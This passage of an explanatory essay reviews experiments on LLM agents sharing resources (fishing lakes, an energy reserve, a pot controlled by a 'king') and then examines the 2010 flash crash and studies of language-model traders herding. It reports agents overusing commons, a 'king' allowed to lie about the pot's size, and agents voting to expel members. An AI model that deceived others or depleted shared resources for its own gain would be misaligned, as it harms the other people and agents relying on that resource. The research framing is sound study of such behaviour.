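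At that rate the group wanted about 1.8 kilowatt-hours more per round than the reserve could replace. The agents could have closed the gap if each had given up roughly half a kilowatt-hour of its 10 each night. Instead, they protected their supply in the early rounds and went short in the later ones.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared these runs with two calculated benchmarks. In one, a planner chooses the single policy that is best for all four households together. In the other, called open access, each household does what is best for itself. Both benchmarks depend on how much future electricity counts. If each round counts 95 per cent as much as the one before, electricity ten rounds from now is worth about 60 per cent of electricity today, and both the planner and the selfish households preserve the reserve. At 90 per cent, that electricity is worth only about 35 per cent, and the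 selfish households run the reserve down about as badly as Grok-4.3 did.

Self-interest ruined the commons here only when combined with impatience, although Hardin's argument implies that self-interest alone is enough. This doesn't mean the models have an internal discount rate, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that poor planning, a partial understanding of how the reserve refills or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern. Their benchmarks also assume that the game goes on forever and that households never change their policy, while the agents played 24 rounds without knowing when the game would end.

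### Groups of up to 256

In a group of four or five, each agent can affect the outcome. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied larger groups by having models write their strategies as short programs before play. For each of three games, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 programs when told to serve the group and 512 when told to be selfish. The programs then played in groups of 4 to 256.

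In the common-pool game, a restrained player takes half of an equal share of the stock, and a greedy player takes the full share. If all players are restrained, half the stock remains and grows back completely, but if all are greedy in the same round, the stock runs out and never recovers.

Under the game's growth formula, a single greedy player lowers the next round's stock by about 16 per cent in a group of four, but by less than 1 per cent in a group of 64. In either group, the greedy player doubles what it takes that round.

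Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who occasionally copied the model and instruction chosen by a user whose agent had earned more. When the agents played in groups of four, welfare settled at 91 per cent, where 0 is the worst possible total and 100 is the best, and 56 per cent of users had chosen the group-minded instruction. In groups of 64, welfare fell to 15 per cent and the share of users choosing the group-minded instruction fell to 19 per cent.

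Random grouping is part of the explanation. If half of all users choose the group-minded instruction, about one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of group-minded agents. These groups do very well, so other users copy the instruction. A group of 64 will almost never consist entirely of group-minded agents, so users have no such success to copy, and in almost every group a selfish agent earns more than the restrained ones.

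This result depends heavily on the assumption that users see what others earn and imitate them. The experiments with fixed groups don't make that assumption, and they show that large groups don't always fail. When every program came from the group-minded set, and so had an instruction to help the group, Claude's and GPT's groups did well at every size, but Gemini's reached only 50 per cent at a size of 64.

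### One member with power over the pool

Agents don't always have equal power over what they share. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts a 2011 laboratory experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker in which 280 people each played a similar game once. In Borah's version, four copies of a model share a pot of $120 for twelve rounds. Each may take up to $30 a round, and whatever remains then doubles, up to a maximum of $120. The pot collapses if it falls below $12.

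In one variant, a "boss" moves last and sees what the other three have taken, but has the same $30 limit. In another, a "king" moves last and may take everything left. A third variant also lets the king lie to the others about the size of the pot. Across eleven models, survival was 34.5 per cent lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7 per cent lower with a king and 87.3 per cent lower with a king who could lie. GPT-5 preserved the pot in all five runs among equals but in none with a king, while GPT-4o, an older model, preserved it in all five runs of both games.

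A king gains little by emptying the pot. A player earns a third of what it takes, and at the end of the round each of the four players also earns a quarter of what is left. Suppose the others leave $60. A king who takes it all earns $20 and ends the game. If the king takes nothing, it earns $15 and the pot returns to $120. If the others keep behaving the same way, a king who waits until the last round to empty the pot can earn $15 in each of the first eleven rounds and $20 in the last, or $185 in all. In a GPT-4o run that Borah charts, the king did roughly this, taking little until the final round. With GPT-4o-mini, the king took an average of 96 per cent of what was left, and the pot never lasted past the first round.

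### Ostrom's conditions and rules that agents write

Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that people often manage a commons better than this. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the arrangements that made this possible included monitoring, penalties that increase with repeated offences, and governance at several levels. Rehm emphasises another of Ostrom's principles, that the people bound by a rule should have a say in changing it.

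Monitoring lets a community limit what each member takes without harsh punishments. Suppose the limit on the lake is 10 tons and a cheat takes 12. If neighbours always notice, a fine of just over 2 tons makes cheating unprofitable. If they notice only one time in four, the fine has to be more than 8 tons. A mild first penalty also allows for honest mistakes, and it gives a member less reason to leave or retaliate than a ruinous one would.

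Rehm tested whether agents could govern themselves in this way. Five copies of a model shared GovSim's lake, but each now needed 7 tons of fish a round and starved if its catch and savings fell short. After fishing and talking, the agents could propose laws as short Python programs. Software tested each proposal and showed the voters its immediate effects. A law that won a majority ran automatically from then on. Laws could cap catches, move resources between agents or expel a member.

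Five runs with each of eight models gave 40 runs per condition. When the lake could feed everyone, nobody starved in 21 of the 40 groups without laws and 30 of the 40 that could make laws. That fits Ostrom's finding, but after correcting for six comparisons, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The effect also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in none of its five runs without laws and four of five when it could make them, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three successes to one.

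Self-government helped very little when food was short. In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it held only 56 tons of fish, so the group could safely catch 28 tons but needed 35. Only one of the 40 groups with laws avoided starvation, and none of the groups without laws did.

A catch of 28 tons feeds four agents, so expelling one before the lake was overfished would have been enough. An overfished lake feeds fewer. Agents often proposed expulsions but almost always voted them down. In 118 proposals, voters could see who would be expelled. Of these, 91 would have removed at least two members at once, and only one of the 91 passed.

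Starting each group with a common fund of 100 units made expulsion unnecessary, because the fund could cover a shortage of 7 tons a round for all twelve rounds (84 in total). But the agents had to pass a law to share out the fund, and only 10 of 40 groups kept all five members.

Rehm's experiment gave the agents much of what Ostrom's communities had to build themselves. The software automatically recorded every catch and, by default, took back anything an agent caught above a legal cap, so agents never gained by breaking a catch limit. They only had to choose good rules in time. In a real fishery, someone has to watch the boats, and separately run AI agents usually share no software that could enforce a limit on all of them.

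Expulsion is also nearly the opposite of a graduated penalty. In a separate set of votes on a fixed proposal, Rehm told some agents that removing a member required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. This reduced support for expelling another agent by 28 percentage points. Telling agents that the expelled agent would die reduced it by only 10 points. The agents thus gave considerable weight to fair procedure once Rehm had described it.

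### Whether more capable models take less

In the 2024 experiments, the strongest models lasted longest, but newer results are mixed. When Rehm's simulated lake had enough fish and no laws, GPT-5.4 Mini preserved the stock in all five runs, the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano in four, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in three and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. The larger model did better in three of the four pairs from the same company, but GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest GPT model, did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. With five runs per model, these differences give only a rough indication of how the models compare.

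Agents can also manage a resource badly by taking too little. Groups of Mistral Large 3 agents never overfished in those runs, so their lake was full at the start of every round. But on average fewer than two of the five agents survived to the end, because the rest starved.

More reasoning before each decision has helped some models but not others. In the power reserve, a higher effort setting cut Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full level from 46 to 10 per cent, but did not improve GPT's or Grok's results. In Rehm's harshest lake, extended reasoning raised the number of groups without starvation from 1 to 11 out of 40, but it cut the average survival of Qwen 3.5 Flash groups from 10.4 rounds to 2.8. Borah cites an experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues in which reasoning models more often refused to pay the cost of punishing others and left the group to bear it.

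Most of the models in these 2026 experiments were small, cheap versions, because a simulation calls a model thousands of times. None was among the strongest available by autumn 2026. The evidence does not support predictions that greater capability will by itself make models more restrained, or that it will make them greedier.

### Bad arithmetic, bad coordination or a bad instruction

A group of agents can empty its lake because they can't work out the safe catch, because they can't agree on how to divide it, or because someone told them to get as much as possible. These causes need different remedies. Using better models or showing agents the limit may help them work out the safe catch, but neither will stop an agent that knows the limit and has reason to ignore it.

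Poor arithmetic was probably a large part of the problem in 2024, when models choosing alone usually took too much. It explains much less of Borah's results. GPT-4o-mini gave a sustainable answer to all 50 test questions about how much to take, and then immediately emptied the king's pot. All six models that Borah tested correctly answered at least 92 per cent of the questions about whether patience leads to a better result. They could find the right answer when asked, but several didn't act on it during the game.

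Coordination is harder to isolate. Removing discussion from GovSim made overuse worse, so talking seems to help. But most of Borah's groups of equals preserved the shared resource without any discussion, perhaps because four identical players can all guess that an equal split is the obvious solution. Groups with a boss or king lack that symmetry. In Willis and colleagues' results, the clearest sign of a coordination problem is that Gemini's group-minded programs did well in groups of four but poorly in groups of 64 under the same instruction.

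Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit without concern for the others. The number of runs that lasted the year fell from 8 of 15 to 5. In some of the remaining runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to take less.

An agent told to maximise its own gain ruins a shared resource when it looks only a few steps ahead, or when others will bear most of the harm. The patient selfish households in the energy benchmark did not ruin theirs. The second condition applies to many agents outside the laboratory, which therefore have less reason for restraint than the simulated ones. An agent that overfishes in these simulations goes hungry later, whereas a crawler that has finished copying a site loses nothing when the site slows down.

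### How far a simulated lake resembles a server

GovSim gives its agents the exact size of the fish stock and its growth rate, whereas someone whose agent sends requests to GitHub can't see how close a database is to its limit. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, studied a game in which rival powers share a biosphere. Their agents wrongly believed that green energy could restore it. Showing them the biosphere's current level reduced the damage, as did giving them a record of how far others had kept their word. This suggests that simulations with a visible stock make agents look more careful than they would be without that information. The comparison is loose, though, because the game also involved military attacks.

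The groups in these experiments are nearly always copies of one model. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose this design so that the harm from depletion would fall on the same model that caused it. Using copies may make cooperation easier, since they tend to reason alike and can settle on the same equal share, but it may also make failure more complete, since they can all miss the same problem. The design is less artificial than it looks because most agent products are built on a few models, although products give the same model different instructions and tools.

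Fishing games and Hardin's pasture are also standard examples in economics courses, and GovSim's code has been public since 2024, so a model may recognise the exercise and give the expected answer. Piatti and colleagues found that models did better in the fishery than in the pasture or pollution versions, and suggest that the fishery is easier because it has one quantity to track instead of two. Familiarity could also explain the difference. An agent fixing a bug or comparing flights gets no such hint that it is using a shared resource.

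Wording can matter more than any of these factors. Rehm had agents vote on a law that would permanently remove them from the group when the lake could no longer feed everyone. With no added note, 34 per cent of votes were for the law. With the same models, lake and law, adding a sentence about duty to the community raised support to 91 per cent, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent.

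The form of the ballot had a similar effect. In another series of votes, agents approved an expulsion 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the member who would be removed, and 55 per cent when the same rule would take effect only later and the preview named nobody. Two-thirds of the voters in the second case mentioned the removal in their explanations, so most understood what the rule would do. A result such as GPT-4o's 53 per cent survival rate therefore applies to the model with one particular prompt, and another prompt could produce a very different figure.

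## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Rehm's agents voted very differently on the same law when one sentence of the prompt changed, so simulations are a weak guide to what programs do when real money is at stake. Financial markets provide evidence from outside the laboratory, because automated traders have operated in them together for decades and exchanges record every trade. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. None of the programs involved was an AI agent, and the one blamed most followed a single arithmetic rule.

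### Order books, market makers and liquidity

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of people's offers to buy or sell, with the price and quantity of each. Liquidity is the volume that people can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. Suppose a book contains offers to buy 10 contracts at $100, 10 at $99 and 10 at $95. It has enough liquidity for someone to sell 5 contracts at once and get $100 for each. Someone who sells 25 gets $100 for the first ten, $99 for the next ten and $95 for the last five, and the best remaining offer falls to $95.

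Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so market makers offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. They earn the difference, and they try to hold few contracts at any time because a fall in the price would cost them money. High-frequency traders also buy and sell all day while holding few contracts, but they use faster computers. Both can hold a seller's contracts for seconds or minutes, but they then need a buyer who wants to keep them.

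The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth about $55,000 at the time. Investors use it to bet on or insure against moves in the whole share market without trading hundreds of separate shares.

### The afternoon by the clock

Staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the day in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. Investors were already worried about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. New York time the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5 per cent, and offers to buy the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

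At 2:32 a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as insurance for shares it owned. The seller was Waddell & Reed of Kansas, according to *The New York Times*, quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reproduces the staff's summary. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale, the seller had combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell. This time all 75,000 contracts sold in about 20 minutes.

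High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers and built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. From 2:41 to 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, and the E-mini fell 3 per cent. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

Few buyers now wanted to keep the contracts, so the high-frequency traders bought them from one another and resold them to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7 per cent. Offers to buy were down to about $58 million, or fewer than 1,050 contracts. At its average pace until then, the selling program alone could have used up those offers in under half a minute.

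At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the drop.

Many individual shares were still falling while the E-mini recovered. Trading firms had set their programs to pause if prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Some feared that their data was wrong or that there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Others worried that exchanges would later cancel some of their trades, leaving them with only one side of a deal. Many then cut back their trading or stopped altogether. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but because they were all reacting to the same falling prices, many buyers left at once.

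For some orders to sell at any price, the only bids left were then stub quotes, placeholders that market makers posted far from the market price because they had to quote something. A few shares sold for a cent, and some orders to buy were filled at $100,000 a share. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 98 per cent of the shares traded went for within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price, but more than 20,000 trades were at prices at least 60 per cent away from it. After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel all of those trades.

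### How selling raised its own target

Selling a fixed share of volume is normally cautious, because the program sells little when the market is quiet and more when it is busy. The method assumes that high volume is a sign of many willing buyers, but on 6 May volume also rose because the same contracts kept changing hands. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes the resulting loop, in which the sales increased volume and the program responded by selling faster.

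Suppose a program sells 10 per cent of the previous minute's volume, and everyone else trades 1,000 contracts a minute. At the current price, buyers who intend to hold the contracts will take up to 120 a minute from the program. If it sells directly to them, it sells 100 in the first minute, which raises total volume to 1,100. It then sells 110 in the second minute and levels off at about 111, so these buyers can take all the contracts it sells.

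Now suppose that fast traders buy the contracts first and pass them around, so that each contract trades five times within the minute. The first 100 sales then add 500 to volume, for a total of 1,500. The program sells 150 in the second minute, 175 in the third and eventually close to 200 a minute. From the second minute on, it sells more than the lasting buyers will take, so the price has to fall until it attracts others. The extra trades between fast traders have raised the program's sales by about 80 per cent without adding any lasting buyers.

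In general, let s be the program's share of volume, m the number of times each contract it sells trades within the minute, and B the volume from everyone else. If V is one minute's volume, then

next minute's volume = B + msV

When ms is below 1, volume settles at B/(1 − ms). When ms is 1 or more, volume grows every minute until the program has sold everything or something interrupts the growth. At a share of 9 per cent, ms reaches 1 when each contract trades about 11 times.

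The published figures don't give m directly. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used the exchange's records of every E-mini trade that day and put the rise in volume at 14 times the size of the selling program. But that rise includes trades by people who were reacting to the falling price and may never have traded the program's contracts.

The staff's figures give a rough upper limit on the loop's effect. High-frequency traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts from 2:41 to 2:44, and 9 per cent of that is 12,600, so their trading can explain at most a little over a third of the 35,000 contracts that the program sold before the pause. The trading in the 14 seconds that ended one second before the pause came too late to add much to the fall. It mostly raised the program's target for the minute after the pause, when the price was already rising.

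### How much one seller can explain

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, disputed the emphasis on the seller. It said that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of the day's volume, that the seller made less than 5 per cent of all sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, and that more than half of the program's sales took place while the price was rising. CME had an interest in defending its market, but the regulators' figures support the last point. If the program sold 35,000 contracts before the pause, it sold 40,000 afterwards, or about 2,700 a minute while the price was falling and roughly 7,000 a minute while it was rising. Heavy selling was therefore not enough to make the price fall, and the outcome depended on how many people wanted to buy.

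The program based its sales on the previous minute's trading volume, which may explain why they made up less than 5 per cent of volume when the target was 9 per cent. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9 per cent of the first minute's volume is only 4.5 per cent of the second's.

The seller's share of total volume also understates its importance, because so much of that volume was contracts that traders bought and then resold. Kirilenko and colleagues separated out the accounts that ended the day having mostly sold or mostly bought. They found that during the fall, the sellers in this group had net sales of about 83,600 contracts, while the buyers had net purchases of about 49,700. The program sold 35,000 contracts, which was over 40 per cent of those net sales and slightly more than the gap of about 34,000 between net sales and net purchases. The market would not necessarily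 have balanced without the program, since some of the buyers came only because the price had dropped, and some of the sellers probably sold for the same reason.

The large sale explains much of the pressure, but not why the price dropped so steeply at 2:41, nine minutes after the program started. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*).

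### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues classed 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini that day as high-frequency traders. These 16 generated about 29 per cent of the trading volume but together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. To absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts, they would have had to take on far more risk than they did on any of the previous three days.

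In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". They illustrate how with a stylised example in which the remaining offers to buy at 1,000.00 index points total only 100 contracts. Fast traders sell 100 contracts to those buyers, then offer to buy 100 at the next price down, 999.75. If the price keeps falling, they buy back their contracts a quarter of a point lower, for a profit of $1,250. If it doesn't, they can usually get out without a loss.

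In trading records from the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders made 34 per cent of sales to buyers already waiting in the order book, but 55 per cent of such sales among the last 100 contracts before the price fell. On a calm day, selling to the last waiting buyers only brings a price change forward by milliseconds. In a rapid fall, it uses up the remaining buy orders sooner and gives slower market makers a reason to leave.

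In the more cautious version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2017, Kirilenko and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from prices and holdings moving together, and emphasise that the high-frequency traders' pattern did not change as the price fell. This consistency makes a malfunction unlikely. Behaviour that did little harm on Wednesday may have done much more on Thursday, when there were fewer buyers.

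These data cover only completed trades, so they don't show orders that traders placed and then withdrew. A later criminal case was about such orders.

### The prosecution of Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with 22 counts including fraud and market manipulation. They accused him of spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel so that other traders would misjudge supply or demand. On the day of the crash his software offered about $200 million of E-mini contracts for sale at prices above the market. It replaced or changed those orders some 19,000 times, moving them whenever the price came close. Traders who saw these orders might lower their own prices or put off buying. The CFTC held Sarao at least significantly responsible for the imbalance in orders. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing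 in 2016.

His orders may help to explain why buyers were scarce, which regulators in 2010 attributed largely to nervousness. But by the prosecutors' own account, he cancelled the orders at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. They were worth about a twentieth of the fund manager's sale. Prosecutors also alleged that he had been manipulating the market since 2009, and his spoofing on other days did not end in a crash. At most, he seems to have weakened a market that was already fragile. Still, his involvement means that the flash crash isn't a pure example of harm without an attacker.

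### A broken link between two markets

Arbitrage normally helps a market absorb a large sale. If the E-mini becomes cheap compared with the shares in the index, arbitrageurs buy it and sell the shares, which spreads the sale across buyers in both markets. If arbitrage stops, the seller has to find all the buyers in one market.

This may have happened on 6 May, according to Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. In Kirilenko and colleagues' summary of the argument, the usual relationship between the E-mini and a large fund that tracks the same index may have broken down during the crash and the recovery. That could explain the timing, because a sale that two markets had been absorbing for nine minutes could suddenly have been too large for one. It would not explain why the arbitrageurs stopped.

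However, arbitrage firms told the regulators' staff that they were buying E-minis and selling shares throughout the steepest fall. The group of accounts that probably included them also bought about 31,000 more contracts than it sold over the 13 minutes of decline, which covers most of the gap between lasting sellers and lasting buyers. But a one-minute break could easily go unnoticed in a 13-minute total, so neither piece of evidence rules out a brief break.

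The type of orders the seller used is also disputed. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller's program never used market orders, which sell immediately at the prices buyers are offering. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were market orders. The explanations for the crash are more compatible than they first appear, because a large sale, thin buying, fast resale and a short break in arbitrage could each have made the others worse. Researchers cannot rerun the crash to test which of these factors were necessary.

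### Trading halts and price bands

The Chicago exchange's pause was a circuit breaker, the kind of automatic rule that GitHub lacked on 26 August. It took effect when the next trades would have moved the E-mini outside its permitted range of six index points, or about 0.6 per cent, in either direction. For five seconds traders could place, change or cancel orders but could not trade. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction that matched the waiting orders at a single price.

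The five-second pause probably worked mainly by giving buyers time to see a low price and respond. It can't have worked mainly by slowing the selling program, because five seconds without trades barely changes a one-minute count of volume, and the program sold faster afterwards. During the 23 minutes of recovery, lasting sellers sold about 110,200 contracts net and lasting buyers bought about 110,400, so the gap between them had closed. The price might have turned without the pause, but the timing is good evidence that the pause did no harm.

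US regulators soon added trading pauses for individual shares, and later replaced them with price bands. Exchanges may not execute a trade outside the band, so a share worth $40 can no longer trade at one cent a moment later. For most large US shares, the band normally extends 5 per cent either side of the average price over the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

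Other breakers halt the entire US share market. In 2010 the lowest threshold was a fall of 10 per cent, which the Dow did not reach during the crash. The thresholds are now falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent in the S&P 500. The first two stop trading for 15 minutes and the third ends trading for the day. These breakers halted trading in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The MWCB Working Group reviewed them and concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. This is hard to confirm because the Federal Reserve was taking emergency measures in the same weeks.

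Halting one market can also disconnect its prices from those in another. On 24 August 2015, price bands triggered more than 1,200 pauses in individual shares and funds. A trader can't easily work out what a fund is worth when some of the shares it holds have stopped trading, and many funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth. In 2010, CME had argued that all share and futures markets should have the same limits and pauses.

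### China's four-day experiment

Critics of circuit breakers argue that they make people rush to sell before a halt. Suppose trading stops for the day after a fall of 7 per cent, and the market is already down 6. An investor who needs cash by tonight would rather wait for a better price, but waiting risks being unable to sell in time. If enough investors sell early, they cause the halt they feared. Economists call this the magnet effect. In the variance formula, a public threshold can raise the correlation between traders just when the market is weakest, because they all see the same signal.

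China introduced a circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5 per cent fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the first threshold soon after 1 p.m. and the second a few minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it fell 5 per cent within 15 minutes of the opening, and the market closed for the day about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four days of trading, and acknowledged a magnet effect.

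The speed of the second falls fits the idea that investors were racing to get out, but they had other reasons to sell. China's currency was falling, manufacturing figures were weak, and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire. The design probably made things worse, because after the first halt a further fall of only two percentage points would stop trading until the next day. In the United States the first two thresholds are six points apart, and even the second halt lasts only 15 minutes. Chicago's pause lasted five seconds, so traders had almost no reason to rush to sell before it began.

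### What carries over to AI agents

The flash crash shows that a population of programs can destabilise its environment without being intelligent. The selling program set its pace by multiplying recent trading volume by 0.09. A person chose that rule, and an AI agent that followed it would have sold just as fast. A more capable agent might have noticed that the price was collapsing and stopped to ask whether to continue, but only if its instructions allowed it.

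No one has shown that any participant wanted a crash. The fund manager was hedging against losses, the fast traders were keeping their holdings small, and the firms that withdrew were protecting themselves from bad data. Even Sarao, who set out to deceive, was trying to profit from ordinary price movements.

The quick recovery is the part of the flash crash least likely to recur in failures caused by AI agents. The companies in the index were worth about as much at 2:45 as at 2:30, so the lower price was a bargain, and people who could afford to hold shares had a reason to buy. But nobody makes money by bringing spare capacity to an overloaded server, and its clients may send their requests again. Markets recover quickly only if some traders judge the price differently from those who are selling, and this is less certain if many traders rely on the same language model.

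## Do language-model traders herd?

If many traders ask the same few language models how to respond to a piece of news, they may all place the same order at once, leaving too few people to take the other side. People often call this herding, but in the strict sense, traders herd when they ignore their own information and follow other traders. They can also reach the same answer independently, because they use the same model or read the same report.

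Suppose a company announces layoffs and its shares fall. An agent that sells because others are selling is herding, whereas one that sells because its model treats layoffs as bad news would have sold even if it couldn't see anyone else's orders. Publishing trades with a delay might slow the first agent but wouldn't affect the second. Giving traders different models makes them less likely to all interpret the announcement the same way, but they can still all sell because the price is falling.

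### A hundred traders who each err one day in ten

Suppose 100 traders each decide once a day whether to buy or sell one share, and each is wrong one day in ten. If their errors are independent, about 10 are wrong on a typical day, and 20 or more are wrong only about one day in 500. Correct trades therefore outnumber wrong ones, and the group pushes the price in the right direction, practically every day.

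Now suppose all 100 use one model that always gives them the same answer. They are all right on nine days in ten, but on the remaining days all 100 orders push the price the wrong way, with none against them. Each trader is still right 90 per cent of the time, so testing the traders one by one would show no difference between the two groups.

Copying can produce the same result. If one trader decides alone and the other 99 follow, all 100 are wrong whenever the first trader is, which is one day in ten. Someone who saw only the orders couldn't tell whether the traders had copied.

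### A herding experiment, repeated with models

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2026) tested whether language models copy other traders. They had four models repeat a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, in which 32 finance professionals traded an imaginary asset. The asset's price starts at 50, and after a news event its true value is either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal, white for good or blue for bad, that is right 70 per cent of the time. Traders also see what earlier traders did, and say whether they would buy, sell or do nothing for each colour.

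A trader is ignoring the signal if it would make the same trade whichever colour the signal was. This counts as herding if the trade matches the majority of earlier trades.

The experiment has two versions. In one, the price adjusts fully to what each trade reveals, so traders always do best by following their own signals. In the other, whoever sets the price doesn't know whether there has been any news and adjusts it too little. Earlier trades then contain information that the price doesn't yet reflect, so herding can be profitable.

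| Share of decisions | People, full adjustment | Models, full adjustment | People, weak adjustment | Models, weak adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought on good signal, sold on bad | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Made the same trade after either signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Of these, followed the majority | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |

(The last row is also a share of all decisions.)

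The models never herded. But the professionals didn't herd much either, so there was little room for the models to do better.

The models also avoided herding for a poor reason: they mostly overlooked the other traders. In one session with weak adjustment, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold and one had done nothing, and the price stood at 62. In the experiment, each purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by about 2.26, and each sale divides them by the same amount. Three more purchases than sales therefore raise the odds from even to about 11.5 to 1. A bad signal multiplies those odds by 3/7, which lowers them to about 4.9 to 1 and gives an expected value of 83, so a trader who receives one should still buy at 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered only its bad signal, valued the asset at 30 and sold.

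Hansen and Lee then gave the models extra guidance on making the most profitable decision. In the version with weak adjustment, the models now herded in 47 per cent of decisions, and their average payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95. Hansen and Lee treat this guidance as a stand-in for the tuning that financial firms would probably do before trading with a model. If they are right, the original result is better evidence about untuned models than about the agents that firms would run.

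### Why less copying does not settle the matter

In one variation of the experiment, models made the same error without copying one another. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the models followed their signals in 99 per cent of decisions. When the colours were reversed, they did so in only 51 per cent, and in a quarter of decisions they did the opposite, buying on bad news and selling on good. They seem to have learned from human writing that red means danger, and that association was stronger than the instructions.

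The design also gives each agent its own signal, so when agents follow their signals, about 30 per cent of them are wrong at any time. If they all received the same signal and followed it, they would all be wrong together 30 per cent of the time. With weak price adjustment, three of the four models followed their signals in every decision. This behaviour looks independent when the signals differ, but it would produce identical orders if the agents all read the same news.

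In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) gave the same news to all 15 agents in each simulated market. The agents had different amounts of cash, holdings and goals, such as steady income or preserving capital. In some markets all 15 ran on the same small model, and in others five ran on Llama, five on Qwen and five on Mistral. When a company announced that it would issue new shares, in every run the agents in all-Mistral markets placed only buy orders and those in all-Qwen markets placed only sell orders. Only 4 of 30 mixed markets were one-sided. Copying is unlikely to explain much of this, because the agents couldn't see one another's reasoning and the price barely moved.

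The same announcement thus led two models to opposite conclusions, so mixing models could help stabilise markets, but only if all of them trade. In the mixed markets, Li and Bandyopadhyay compared a plain layoff announcement with one that added explanation. Mistral agents acted on 14 per cent of their opportunities after the plain version and 75 per cent after the longer one. They were a third of the traders in both cases, but their share of all orders rose from 17.5 to 57.4 per cent. Across all runs, a surplus of 54 sell orders became a surplus of 55 buy orders.

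A follow-up with six other events kept the facts identical and added one favourable and one unfavourable comment. This shifted an average of 21 per cent of orders from some models to others, and a repeat with different wording shifted 14 per cent. In three of the six events, however, which models gained orders depended on the wording. Counting the models that traders have installed can therefore overstate the variety of the orders that reach the market. Neither experiment shows whether this would make prices less accurate, because the simulated shares had no independent true value to compare the prices with.

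Identical orders do harm only when they are wrong. In the simulations of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, a share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and each agent saw a rough estimate of that value. The more language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the more closely the price followed the true value. When every agent also saw eight comments claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high, the average pricing error in markets made up only of language models rose to between five and seven times its level with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders pushed the price in the right direction 42 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent when the comments were neutral.

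The agents could have made this mistake without copying one another. But the comments also instructed them to trade on the lower estimate, and every agent read those comments in every round, so an ordinary misleading article would probably have a weaker effect.

### Copying through the price

Agents that never see one another's orders can still follow one another by watching the price. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied this with 15 models in a market that earlier researchers had designed for people. Six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. It pays an average of 3 per period and the interest rate is 5 per cent, so it is worth 3/0.05 = 60. The agents' forecasts determine the price:

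price now = (average forecast for the next period + 3)/1.05

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60. But suppose the price has just risen from 70 to 80 and the agents expect it to keep rising by 10 a period. They don't yet know the current price, so they extrapolate two periods ahead from 80 and forecast 100. The current price is then 103/1.05, or about 98, instead of the 90 the trend implied. Their forecasts have made the price rise faster than they expected, and if they extrapolate again it will rise faster still.

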